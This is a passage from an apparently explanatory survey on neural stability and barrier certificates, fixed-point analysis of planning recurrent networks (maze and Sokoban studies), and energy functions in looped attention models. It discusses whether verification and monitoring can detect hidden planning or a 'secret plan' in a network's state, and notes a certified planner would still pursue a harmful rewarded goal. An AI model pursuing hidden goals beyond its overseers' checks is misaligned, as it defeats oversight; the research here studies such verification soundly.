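Methods for training barrier certificates have improved similarly. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a training method that bounds violations of the barrier conditions over whole sets of states. Once this bound reaches zero, the barrier function is valid without separate verification.

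### Networks that only supply the proof

A neural network can also serve as the certificate for a system that has no neural controller. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, trained networks to solve an equation by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov,

dW/dt = −Ψ(x)(1 − W),

where Ψ is positive except at the resting state. The solution W is 0 at the resting state and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the basin. For dx/dt = −x + x³, one solution is W = x² with Ψ = 2x². W is below 1 precisely when x is between −1 and 1, which is the whole basin.

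A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so Liu and colleagues had to verify the result and lower the threshold. For a standard two-variable oscillator, the highest threshold they could verify was 0.90 instead of 1, and the certified set covered about 96% of the basin. Polynomial Lyapunov functions, the usual alternative, covered 94%. On a model of a two-machine power system, the networks covered 83% and the polynomials 19%. These networks had two hidden layers of 30 units, and each proof took between 7 minutes and an hour on a laptop.

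To handle more variables, Liu and colleagues trained a separate small network for each of ten coupled oscillators, with 20 state variables in total, and verified the system part by part, which took about 13 hours. The coupling was weak, and at most two other oscillators influenced each one. In a ten-variable system that they treated as a whole, a simple quadratic function certified a larger region than the neural network. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024) extended this work to systems with controllers in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* and also found that quadratic functions can do surprisingly well.

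### What the proofs assume

All these proofs assume known equations of motion. The proof for the quadrotor in Shi and colleagues' study assumes a mass of exactly 0.486 kg and time steps of 0.01 seconds, so it would not cover the same quadrotor with a camera attached. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for neural control barrier certificates also assume full knowledge of the system. Engineers can allow for an uncertain mass by proving the inequality for a range of values, but this makes verification harder. The demonstrations by Yang, Shi and Wei and their colleagues all use simulated systems.

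The systems also have few state variables. Yang and colleagues mention camera images as a goal for future work, and an image has thousands of pixels. The hidden state of a language model typically has thousands of numbers for every token.

A third assumption is a bound on disturbances. Li and colleagues give a condition for discrete steps. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step, then

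V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ν.

When V is at most ρ, the right-hand side is at most ρ − κρ + ν, so the system stays within the threshold as long as ν ≤ κρ. With ρ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the proof covers any number of disturbances that each raise V by up to 0.1, but none that raise it by more.

Finally, someone has to specify the target or the forbidden set. For a pendulum this takes one line.

### Staying close to the training data

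When nobody knows the equations or a list of forbidden states, a more modest aim is to keep a controller in situations that resemble its training data, where its predictions are more reliable. Kang, Gradu and colleagues proposed Lyapunov density models for this purpose in 2022. Let P(x, u) be the density of the training data at state x and action u, which is high for common combinations and low for rare ones. The model assigns to each combination the value

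G(x, u) = max{ −log P(x, u), min over u′ of G(x′, u′) },

where x′ is the next state. G is therefore the rarity of the rarest situation the controller will meet if it takes action u now and afterwards always chooses the actions that keep this number as low as possible. If G is at most c, the present combination has a density of at least e^(−c), and the next state offers an action for which G is again at most c. A controller that always chooses such an action never leaves the region where the density is at least e^(−c). Along this path G never increases, so it works like a Lyapunov function.

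Suppose a car can take one of two roads. The first starts out common in the data, with a rarity of 1, but ends on a mountain track with a rarity of 6. The second has a rarity of 3 all the way. A rule based only on the rarity of the next step would select the first road. G is 6 for the first road and 3 for the second, so a limit of 4 on G permits only the second.

The guarantee is exact only if G is exact, but the controller has to learn both the density and the effects of actions from data, and errors are most likely where data is scarce. Familiar situations can also be harmful. For example, a controller can commit fraud while staying close to the data if the data contains many examples of fraud.

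### Guarantees for general AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a world model, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier to extend such guarantees to general AI systems. The pendulum has all three. Its equations of motion are the world model, and its target and safe region are the specification. It is unclear whether we can supply them for an AI system that writes software, advises people or runs a company.

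The first objection is that such tasks have no adequate world model. The equations of the quadrotor fit on a few lines, but nobody has equations for how people will react to an email. If the model is wrong, even a valid proof about it can fail to predict what happens.

The model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the real world lies within its stated uncertainty, which is how the pendulum proofs handle disturbances. But wide uncertainty can make the proof impossible. Under the condition ν ≤ κρ, for example, a controller that removes 10% of V per step cannot offset disturbances that add 20% of the threshold. If a model includes every reaction people might have to an email, some will probably be harmful, and the verifier will then have to reject every email.

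Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help write the models and proofs. AI models have already produced the computer-checked proofs that stability is undecidable, which supports the expectation about proofs. But a proof checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from a model. Checking whether the model matches the world requires measurements and experiments, which are slower and can't cover every situation. Engineers can add a monitor that switches to a simple backup controller when observations contradict the model. This helps if the contradiction appears before the harm is done and the backup is safe in that situation.

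The second objection is that a crash is easy to specify in terms of positions and velocities, but manipulation, loss of human control and unfairness have no agreed specification of this kind. In the University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?*, an article about the work on physics-informed networks, Jun Liu says that human judgment will always guide areas such as ethics.

Defenders of the proposal can answer that a partial specification is still useful. A proof that an AI system running a power grid never overloads a line would be valuable even if it did not cover everything the system might do wrong. This is convincing for systems with limited means of acting, but a system with internet access could cause harm in ways that such a proof would not rule out.

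A third problem is size, since the certified controllers have a few dozen units and the largest AI models have billions of weights. This problem can be avoided because the proof does not have to cover the large model. A control barrier function guarantees that in every safe state, at least one action meets the condition dB/dt ≤ −αB. A small program can then replace any proposed action that violates the condition, as the judge does in Melo and colleagues' design. In the heated room, the program needs only the temperature and how fast a given amount of power raises it. The limit of 30°C then holds however complicated the model is and whatever it is trying to achieve. For an AI assistant, the program would need an equally reliable way to predict the effects of a message, so the first two problems would still apply.

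The proposal is therefore most promising where engineers can measure the relevant state, predict how actions change it and define the harm in terms of that state, as in power grids, vehicles and some industrial processes. For open-ended AI systems, engineers mainly lack the world model and the specification, and faster verifiers will not provide them.

### A certified controller pursues a goal

The controllers in these demonstrations are strongly goal-directed. The network of Wei and colleagues brings the pendulum upright from about three quarters of the states in the box, despite pushes and friction. This is optimization by Flint's definition, because the system moves toward a small target from a large basin. The Lyapunov function proves that the system reaches its target, and enlarging the certified region extends the proof to more starting states. Theorems on inverse optimality imply that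 many such controllers are also optimal for some objective function.

The proof excludes a set of states. The pendulum cannot fall over if it starts inside the threshold, so any goal that requires it to fall cannot be achieved. Goals compatible with the safe region remain possible. For example, a barrier certificate that keeps a drone between 5 and 50 meters above the ground would rule out crashes into the ground, but the drone could still follow a person down the street at a height of 10 meters. To exclude this, the state in the proof would have to include the person's position, and the forbidden set would have to specify what counts as following.

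Even the target can change without affecting the proof. The model of the quadrotor whose full state is known has the same equations of motion at every point in the air, and the controller receives the drone's position relative to the target. If someone moves the target, even into the path of an airliner, the same network will fly the drone there, with the same Lyapunov function and the same certified region around the new point.

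## Controlled experiments: recurrent networks that learned to plan

Engineers who certify a controller choose a design for which they can find a Lyapunov function. Developers train most recurrent networks without this constraint, and usually nobody knows an energy function for the finished network. To find where its hidden state settles, researchers therefore search for resting states numerically. Experiments on networks that have learned to plan routes or solve puzzles show how much such a search can reveal about goals.

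### Finding fixed points in a trained network

At every step, a recurrent network replaces its hidden state h with F(h, x), where x is the current input. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak described a method for finding its fixed points, the states with F(h, x) = h. In the form that researchers now use, it works as follows:

1. Record many hidden states while the network performs its task.
2. Starting from each of them, use gradient descent to minimize q(h) = ½|F(h, x) − h|², which measures how fast the state moves. It is zero only at fixed points. States where it is very small but not zero are called slow points.
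3. At each point found, calculate the matrix J that describes how the next state responds to small changes in the present one. A small deviation d from a fixed point becomes approximately Jd after one step.

Each eigenvalue of J is the factor by which one step multiplies a small deviation along the matching eigenvector. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, nearby states converge to the fixed point. If any is larger than 1, some nearby states move away from it. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) bases this analysis on the Hartman-Grobman theorem. By that theorem, a network near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, provided no eigenvalue has size exactly 1.

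In a well-known 2019 application, Niru Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues studied networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive. They found that the fixed points of such networks lie approximately along a line, called a line attractor. A word like "excellent" pushes the state toward one end and a word like "awful" toward the other, so the position on the line is a running total of the evidence. The total lasts because the eigenvalue along the line is close to 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, a deviation takes 69 steps to shrink by half, compared with fewer than 7 for 0.9.

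On a perfect line attractor, this eigenvalue is exactly 1, the case the theorem excludes. According to *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks*, this has not caused major problems in practice. But it would matter for a proof, because a tiny change in the weights can replace a line of fixed points with a few isolated ones, or with none.

*Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) applied the same method to networks with a memory task. For each of two memory periods, the researchers sampled 1,000 states, kept the 100 slowest points that the search produced, and calculated the largest eigenvalue at each. They call the speed of the state its "energy", but it is not a Lyapunov function, because the network's own dynamics can increase it even though the search minimizes it. Under dx/dt = x(1 − x), for example, a state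 that starts at 0.01 speeds up until it reaches 0.5, then slows down as it approaches 1.

### Why the search cannot prove that it found everything

The first problem is the choice of starting states. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started its search from 10,000 hidden states recorded while the network classified reviews. If one in 10,000 recorded states leads the search to a particular fixed point, a random sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing it. A fixed point that the network approaches only after very unusual inputs may not be near any recorded state. The study also looked for fixed points without any input, and a network can have different fixed points for every input.

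The need for a threshold is another weakness, because a computer rarely finds a q of exactly zero. Take the system dx/dt = ε + x². If ε is 0.0001, the system has no fixed point, but it slows to a speed of 0.0001 at x = 0 and takes about π/√ε, or 314 units of time, to pass through. If ε is −0.0001, it has two fixed points, at −0.01 and 0.01, and states that start to the left of 0.01 settle at −0.01. A search that accepts every state with a speed below 0.001 reports slow points in both cases. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) studies slow regions without a fixed point, called ghosts, in recurrent networks.

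*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes such thresholds as subjective and adds that a linear approximation is valid only near a fixed point, not near a slow point. A single linear approximation cannot describe a region that contains several isolated fixed points, a cycle or a chaotic attractor. A network could therefore carry out a computation on a cycle that a list of fixed points would not include.

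A complete search for fixed points is possible in some networks, but it usually takes too much computation. If each unit's output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, the network is linear as long as no unit crosses its threshold. One can then solve a system of linear equations for each combination of active and inactive units and check whether the solution has that combination. But N units have 2ᴺ combinations (*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, 2024), which is about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ for 800 units.

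The number is much smaller if the weights can produce activity in only a few independent directions, because the state can then reach only some of the combinations. For 800 units, two directions allow at most 320,401 combinations, which a computer can check, but 50 directions allow about 10⁸⁰. Branch-and-bound verification could also prove that a region contains no fixed points, but the computation would grow exponentially with the number of units, as it does for controllers.

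### A network whose resting states are routes

In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) designed a recurrent network, called a spacetime attractor, that plans by settling. They propose it as a theory of how the prefrontal cortex plans, but their experiments use artificial networks.

The network has a separate unit for each combination of a location and a number of moves into the future. If the unit for "kitchen, three moves from now" is active, the plan puts the agent in the kitchen after three moves. Units for neighboring locations excite each other if their times are one move apart, so the weights contain the map of the maze, copied once for every move. Units for the same time but different locations inhibit each other. A stable pattern of activity therefore describes a connected route.

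Two kinds of input select the route. One anchors the plan at the agent's present location. The other gives the reward available at each location at each future time. For example, someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four would have a reward at the restaurant for the first time and at the cinema for the second. At rest, the activity of each unit is proportional to

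exp(β × reward) × (activity of neighbors one move earlier) × (activity of neighbors one move later),

where β determines how strongly reward counts. The agent makes the first move of the route, and the rest of the plan shifts forward by one move.

Two separate corridors, left and right, are enough to show how settling adds up rewards. Let u be the logarithm of the odds that the plan has the agent in the left corridor after one move, and v the same after two moves. Let a and b be the amounts by which the left corridor's reward exceeds the right one's at these two times. Without noise, the dynamics reduce to

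τ du/dt = −u + v + βa,

τ dv/dt = −v + u + βb,

where τ is the time constant. The sum u + v changes at the rate β(a + b)/τ, so the corridor with the higher total reward wins. Suppose that a is −0.2 and b is 0.5, with β = 9, the value that Jensen and colleagues normally used. If the network starts undecided, it first leans toward the right for the first move, because the right corridor pays more immediately. After about one time constant, the larger reward farther along the left corridor outweighs this. After eight time constants, which is how long the researchers ran the network before each move, the odds for the left corridor are about 10,000 to 1. If b were only 0.1, the same network with the same weights would choose the right corridor.

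Jensen and colleagues do not give an energy function for their network. They derive a closely related network from a separate loss function for each future time. Each loss measures how far the activity for that time differs from what the reward and the activity for neighboring times imply, and the derivation holds the neighboring activity fixed. Lowering one loss can raise another, so the losses do not automatically combine into an energy function for the whole network. The version they used replaces the probabilities of moving between locations with a list of which locations are connected, and they write that, as far as they know, this version does not optimize any well-defined objective.

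In the special case of the two corridors, we can find an energy function ourselves:

E = ½(u − v)² − β(au + bv).

The energy E satisfies dE/dt = −τ[(du/dt)² + (dv/dt)²] ≤ 0, and a lower limit on activity in the model keeps E from decreasing forever. The rewards a and b appear in the formula, so anyone who knows what u and v stand for can read the goal from it. The proof works because u and v influence each other equally. In a maze where routes branch and meet, one unit's influence on another depends on its share of all the excitation the other receives. These shares generally differ in the two directions, so the proof fails there, though some other Lyapunov function might still exist.

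### What networks learned without being given the design

Jensen and colleagues then trained ordinary recurrent networks of 800 units to see whether they would arrive at the same solution. The networks had to make six moves through a maze of 16 squares. Each square had a random reward between −1 and +1 at each time step. The training signal specified the best next move but no later moves. Penalties on activity and on large weights favored economical solutions. The networks received the reward values only during a planning period before the first move, so they had to remember what they needed.

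Simple classifiers could predict the agent's future locations from the hidden state, even when the agent was at a location the researchers had left out of training. A classifier trained on data from one time to predict the location two moves ahead also worked at other times, so the plan moved through the hidden state as it does in the designed network.

The weights also resembled the design. Since the trained units had no labels, the researchers first found directions in the hidden state that predicted each location at each future time, then calculated how these directions influenced one another. The pattern of influence between times one move apart correlated with the map of the maze at 0.91 on average. It correlated with the maps of other mazes at 0.72, presumably because all mazes on the same grid share many features. The difference between the two correlations is therefore better evidence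 of the resemblance than the 0.91 alone.

To test the dynamics, the researchers chose rewards that made two routes almost equally good. The network settled on the better one. Weakly stimulating a location on the other route had no lasting effect, but strong stimulation switched the represented plan to that entire route, including locations they had not stimulated. When the stimulation ended, the trained network returned to the better route. The designed network could stay with the worse one, which means it had more than one resting state for the same input.

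Jensen and colleagues conclude that the trained network had only one stable fixed point. They tested this by pushing the network's state between two routes, which does not rule out other stable fixed points. If they are right, engineers could treat the network as a fixed rule, the most convenient case for certification. But the network plans six moves ahead, toward whatever the reward input favors. A proof that it always settles in the same state would still hold if someone rewarded a harmful route.

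How closely the networks matched the design depended on their task and size. Networks that learned only to reach a stationary or moving goal did not reliably represent the whole future, and they failed when rewards varied freely. Networks with fewer than about 300 units did not learn the full solution and did worse on the task. When the walls changed from trial to trial, larger networks learned to use the walls as an input that switched off impossible moves. Their weights supported planning in many mazes and did not contain a map of any particular maze.

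### How much of the plan was in the input

The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' objections together with *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. One reviewer suspected that the reward inputs already supplied most of the planning, because they specify the value of every location at every future time. The network might only have to process an action sequence already contained in them. This reviewer also doubted that the network was an attractor network, because it ran for only a few time steps, given how slowly its units respond. Another reviewer asked whether routes persist without continued input.

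Jensen and colleagues reply to part of this in the paper's supplementary discussion. They write that they study how to compute a route from given rewards, and assume the rewards are correct. In a brain, the rewards might come from knowledge (such as what checkmate looks like), an instruction, or circuits elsewhere.

The objection is too strong for the task with random rewards. The input gives the value of each square but not the sequence of squares to visit. In the corridor example, an agent that followed the largest immediate reward would go right, and it would go left only if it combined both rewards with the map. The trained networks' choices also followed the total future reward more closely than the immediate reward. The objection is stronger when the task is to catch a moving goal, because the input includes the goal's position at every future moment.

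The network's weights contain a map and a way to combine rewards, and the input determines which outcome the network pursues. Someone who inspected only the weights could therefore discover a planner without finding any particular goal.

The trained networks received no reward input while they moved, but the researchers could still read the remaining plan from the hidden state. This is some evidence of persistence, since a plan can outlast the input by six moves. It does not show that each route is a resting state without input, because the plan changes after every move and the trial ends soon.

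### A Sokoban plan that reaches fifty steps ahead

The researchers knew which mechanism they were looking for in the spacetime experiments, but in Sokoban they had to find out how a network trained only on rewards had learned to play. In this game, the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve.

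In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on puzzles with four boxes, following a design by Arthur Guez and others. The network has three recurrent layers, which it runs through three times before each move. Training used about two billion moves. The network earned 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for a solved puzzle, and lost 0.1 for each step. The researchers did not give it a model of the game or a search procedure.

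The researchers used probes to look for a plan. Probes are linear formulas that predict something from the hidden state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction a box would next move from there, if any did. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

A probe can make accurate predictions from information the network does not use, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the hidden state h. If p·h is a probe's score for "up", they made the smallest change to h that raised this score to a chosen value and set the scores for other directions to zero. The agent then acted accordingly in 49.3% of all attempts to change box directions. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped a box. When they counted a case as a success if at least one alternative direction worked without an obvious trap, the rate was 82.5%. The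 same test with a probe for the agent's own moves gave only 7.1% and 20.7%, which suggests that the plan mainly concerns the boxes.

The network often recovered from these changes, usually working out a better plan once the researchers stopped enforcing a poor one. In a test puzzle with two equally good routes, a change at the first step was enough to make it follow either route. This behavior resembles an energy landscape with one deep minimum in the first case and two equal minima in the second, but nobody has shown that an energy function governs the network.

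### Pacing to gain time

The network sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, although each step lowered its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps, and proposed that the network used them to gain computing time.

In one test, the researchers let the network run for six steps on the same picture before its first move, and about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another, whenever a cycle was about to begin, they held the agent still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of puzzles, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.

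The plan also improved faster during cycles. On hard puzzles, the probe's accuracy score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step in cycles, compared with 0.60 at similar times outside them. Finally, the researchers trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the networks stood still, but the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same. Together, the tests strongly suggest that most cycles serve the computation, though a few may be accidents.

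Pacing links two of the dynamics that a certificate would have to cover, the agent's movement through the warehouse and the changes in its hidden state. The movement gives the hidden state time to change, and the hidden state then determines where the agent moves.

It is unclear how soon the network settles when the input picture stays the same. Six extra steps raised the share of puzzles it solved by 4.7%, but more than 16 slightly reduced the benefit. The network solved one puzzle with up to 16 extra steps but failed with 32, and it needed 128 to solve another. Some plans therefore still changed after many repetitions of the same input.

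### How the network builds and abandons routes

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no mechanism that compared several plans, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later identified competing routes and a way of choosing between them.

The hidden state has 96 channels, each of which assigns a number to every square of the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 store parts of routes. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead and others store later ones, so two boxes can cross the same square at different times without their plans interfering.

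The network starts partial routes at the boxes and at the targets. Weights called plan extension kernels then copy activity from one square to the next, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the pieces meet. Other weights allow a route to turn, but they are weaker, so the route normally continues straight while it can. Walls produce negative activity. If a route runs into a wall, the plan extension kernels carry the negative values back along the route and erase its last few steps, a form of backtracking that lets an alternative grow. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

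Several experiments tested this account:

- When the researchers removed the memory of previous steps from the 59 route channels, the share of solved puzzles fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while a random selection of 37 route channels gave a drop of 41.3%.
- Changing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probes.
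- To test backtracking, they replaced negative values next to a shrinking route with positive ones. This stopped the route from shrinking in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. Short-term values also fall for other reasons, such as competition between directions.
- In a puzzle with two equally good routes, removing the connections between "down" and "right" left both routes active.

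Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism was not an accident of one training run. However, the researchers could not interpret 21 channels, and they do not know what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

They also tested which routes the network chooses. It usually takes short ones, which fits the penalty of 0.1 per step. But when they gave it two partly finished routes, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each missing two squares, it chose the longer one. Short routes normally win because they are complete sooner. The network thus behaves as if it preferred short routes, although its route channels do not represent length as a penalty.

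*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that this network is a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. The evidence for internal search is good, because the network generates alternatives, prunes some and selects among the rest. Its preference differs from the training reward, but the difference is harmless, and the network still plans how to put boxes on targets.

### Would attractor analysis have found the plans?

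Jensen and colleagues used attractor analysis to test a hypothesis that already specified what the hidden state represented. Without that hypothesis, a search for fixed points in their trained network would have shown only that the state settles and that where it settles depends on the input, which is also true of the review classifiers. The researchers needed to compare the resting state with the agent's later path to recognize it as a route, and they needed the maze to recognize the weights as a map.

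The Sokoban studies identified the plan without looking for fixed points. They observed pacing in the agent's behavior, used probes to link the hidden state to later moves, and used the weights to explain how routes grow. A fixed-point search might have found the state after a route was complete, but it would have been less suited to showing how the network got there, because the network extends and erases routes before it reaches any resting state. The order of events also matters in the symmetric networks that can simulate planners while their energy falls.

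Eigenvalues could have shown which small changes persist, and perhaps where two plans compete, but not that one direction in the hidden state means "push this box left". In both cases, researchers recognized planning by connecting internal states to events in the world.

A search that finds no suspicious fixed points cannot show that a network does not plan, because it may have missed some. Even a complete list of fixed points would not be enough, since the trained spacetime network seems to have a single resting state for each input and still plans. The list would also apply only to the weights and inputs that the researchers examined. When they multiplied the weights that maintain Sokoban plans by 1.2, the network could solve some boards much larger than those in training. With a factor of 1.4 on a large board, its plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

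A stability proof can support a narrower claim, that a network lacks one way to pursue a long-term goal. Suppose that, for any fixed sequence of inputs, every step at least halves the distance between any two hidden states. After 30 steps, any difference is at least a billion times smaller. If a difference that small cannot affect the later computation, the network cannot keep a secret plan in its hidden state for 30 steps.

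The network could still make a new plan from each observation. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a second Sokoban network, without recurrent state, which solved about 59% of medium-difficulty puzzles compared with 77% for the recurrent one. A probe of its layers predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. This network computes its plan from scratch at every move, improving it from the early layers to the middle ones, so it has no recurrent dynamics in which to look for attractors.

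## Controlled experiments: looped attention networks with and without an energy

Nobody designed the Sokoban and maze networks to have an energy function, so those experiments cannot show how much requiring one would hurt performance. Researchers can test this more directly with looped attention networks, by training similar networks with and without the conditions that guarantee an energy. Tomihari and Karakida (2025) made such comparisons on Sudoku in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*.

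### Weaker conditions for an energy

The energy proof for the sphere model of attention needs a symmetric matrix A = QᵀK and a value matrix V that is a positive multiple of it. Tomihari and Karakida looked for weaker conditions. They split A into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part N, which changes sign when its rows and columns trade places. For one attention head, with tokens that glide over a sphere, they proved that

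E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·Axⱼ)

never rises under three conditions:

- V equals S.
- S turns every weighted sum of the starting tokens into another such sum.
- u·Nv = 0 for any two weighted sums u and v of the starting tokens.

The first two conditions keep the tokens within the span of the starting tokens. The third makes N irrelevant within that span, so any two tokens attract each other equally even though A is not symmetric.

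Whether the third condition holds depends on the input. If every pair of vectors could occur together in some input, N would have to be zero, which would again require exact symmetry. The condition is therefore of little use to a developer who needs a proof for every input.

Real layers have several heads, which creates another problem. Each head pulls a token in some direction, and the network adds up the pulls. The slope of the combined energy is also a sum of these pulls, but with each one multiplied by Z, the sum of the exponentials in that head's softmax. Suppose one head pulls a token by +1 with Z = 10, and another pulls it by −2 with Z = 1. The token moves by −1. But the weighted sum is 10 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 8, so the energy falls in the positive direction and this move raises it.

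Tomihari and Karakida avoid the conflict by giving each head its own set of directions, at right angles to those of all other heads. The three single-head conditions also apply to every head. Pulls from different heads then cannot oppose each other, and

dE/dt = −2β Σᵢ Σₕ Zₕᵢ |pull of head h on token i|² ≤ 0.

In a network with 512 numbers per token and eight heads, each head gets 32 directions for its queries and 32 for its keys, half as many as usual. The multi-head theorem also does not cover tokens confined to a sphere. There, only the part of each head's pull that is tangent to the sphere moves a token, and these parts need not be at right angles for different heads. Both theorems assume continuous time, and neither includes feed-forward blocks or masking.

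### How fast nearby states separate

To study networks that break these conditions, Tomihari and Karakida used the Jacobian, the matrix from fixed-point analysis that describes how the next state responds to small changes in the present one. Fixed-point analysis evaluates it at a resting state, whereas they evaluated it at every state along a trajectory. Multiplying the Jacobians of T successive loops gives the effect of a small initial difference on the final state. If G is the largest factor by which such a difference can grow, the maximum Lyapunov exponent is approximately

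(1/T) ln G,

and the approximation becomes exact as T goes to infinity.

With an exponent of −0.1, every small difference shrinks by about 10% per loop in the long run, so 16 loops reduce it to about a fifth. With an exponent of 0.1, some differences grow by about 10% per loop, so they are about five times larger after 16 loops and about 360,000 times larger after 128. With an exponent near zero, differences shrink or grow only slowly, so information can persist through many loops.

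### Sudoku with sixteen loops and more

Their main test network updates its tokens X by the rule

X → rescale[X + η(C + attention(X))],

where C represents the puzzle, which the network receives again in every loop, and η is the step size. The last operation rescales each token. Tomihari and Karakida trained the network with 16 loops on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits. They then tested it on harder puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, where its accuracy kept rising as they added loops.

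Only networks with the rescaling step reached high accuracy. Their exponents clustered near zero, and the successful networks had a maximum exponent of about 0.1. Networks with symmetric weights, which earlier energy theorems describe, had negative exponents and lower accuracy. The exponents followed the same pattern in image classification. A small language model of the same design had a maximum exponent of about 0.2 and predicted text almost as well as a GPT-2 model trained on the same data.

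A positive exponent over 16 loops might only reflect the period before the network settles. To check, Tomihari and Karakida ran the network for 128 loops, added a tiny disturbance, and followed the disturbed and undisturbed states for up to 10,000 more loops. The distance between them grew exponentially, while the state kept jumping between two clusters. A network can therefore do well at Sudoku while its hidden state moves chaotically, presumably because most movements do not change which digit gets the highest score.

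The comparison with symmetric networks is weak, however. Training these networks was so unstable that Tomihari and Karakida stopped after one pass through the data, instead of the standard 100. The shorter training may partly explain their lower accuracy. The exponents also come from a single randomly chosen sample.

Rescaling could in principle provide a proof of settling without any energy. Let R be the smallest length of a token before rescaling, γ the largest learned scale factor, and s the largest factor by which attention can stretch a small difference. One loop then stretches differences by at most

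(γ/R)(1 + ηs).

If this number is below 1 for every state, the network settles in a single resting state for each input, as the clipped network does when its stretch factor is below 1. But a network with a positive exponent cannot meet this condition, so the proof does not apply to the networks that performed best.

### Pushing weights toward an energy

A second experiment provides better evidence about what a network loses by having an energy. Tomihari and Karakida added a training penalty that is zero when the product of the value matrix and the matrix that combines the heads' outputs is symmetric. They also required both matrices to be orthogonal, so each could only rotate or reflect vectors.

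As the penalty became stronger, both the average exponent and the accuracy fell, and networks that had to satisfy the multi-head conditions exactly were the least accurate. Orthogonality explains some of the drop in accuracy, since accuracy was already below the original network's when the penalty had zero weight. With a single head, training failed even on the easier puzzles, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the energy because networks with only one or two heads also did poorly without the penalty.

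Another penalty, spectral regularization, pushes the largest stretch factor of every weight matrix toward 1. It raised accuracy, but it does not guarantee that the network settles, because it limits how much differences grow without forcing them to shrink.

### A pseudo-energy and what it can be used for

Some networks lack a valid energy function but have a quantity that behaves much like one. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built looped networks from oscillators, which are vectors of length 1 that rotate and pull one another into or out of alignment. If xᵢ is the direction of oscillator i, Wᵢⱼ its coupling to oscillator j, and cᵢ the pull of the input, the energy is

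E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ·Wᵢⱼxⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ·xᵢ.

This quantity has the same form as Hopfield's energy. It never rises if the couplings are symmetric numbers, all oscillators share one natural rotation, and that rotation leaves the input vectors unchanged. Miyato and colleagues dropped these conditions because networks without symmetric couplings did better on every task they tried. When attention provides the couplings, they also change with the state, so a step can lower the energy computed with the old couplings but raise the energy computed with the new ones. Tomihari and Karakida call the quantity a pseudo-energy.

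The pseudo-energy is still informative. In a network trained with 16 steps, it fluctuated on easy Sudoku puzzles but roughly leveled off after 32 steps. On harder puzzles it kept falling for longer, and extra steps raised accuracy from 17% to 52%. Low values usually went with correct answers. Miyato and colleagues therefore ran the network from 4,096 random starting states per puzzle, for 128 steps each, and kept the answer with the lowest pseudo-energy. This raised accuracy to 89.5%, whereas choosing the most common answer did not help.

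Tomihari and Karakida offer an explanation for the decline. On Sudoku, the output of attention is close to the product of its Jacobian and the state. Repeated multiplication by a matrix turns a vector toward the directions that the matrix amplifies most, and the pseudo-energy falls as this happens. During a run, the share of the state in the 2% of directions amplified most rose to nearly 40%. The explanation relies on approximations that held in the runs they measured, so it does not guarantee that the pseudo-energy will fall in other runs.

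The pseudo-energy rises and falls on Sudoku, so it cannot certify that a state stays confined to a region, which would require ruling out every exception. It could still serve as a monitoring signal, which only has to be right often enough to improve a decision, such as which of 4,096 answers to keep. When the answer with the lowest pseudo-energy was kept, about one hard puzzle in ten was still wrong. Developers could use such a signal to flag suspicious runs after measuring how often it fails, but the failure rate may be different for inputs unlike those in the test.

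### Training looped models to settle

In 2026, several groups trained looped models to approach stable fixed points without requiring an energy function. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes that many looped language models already approach fixed points as the number of loops grows. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found that the behavior of attention heads stops changing as this happens.

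Yang and colleagues found that their looped networks for addition settled into states that gave inaccurate sums, so they developed a training method called STARS to make those states useful. STARS randomly varies the number of loops during training and penalizes the spectral radius of the Jacobian (the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue), which is below 1 at a stable fixed point. With STARS, the addition network stayed at 100% accuracy however many loops they ran.

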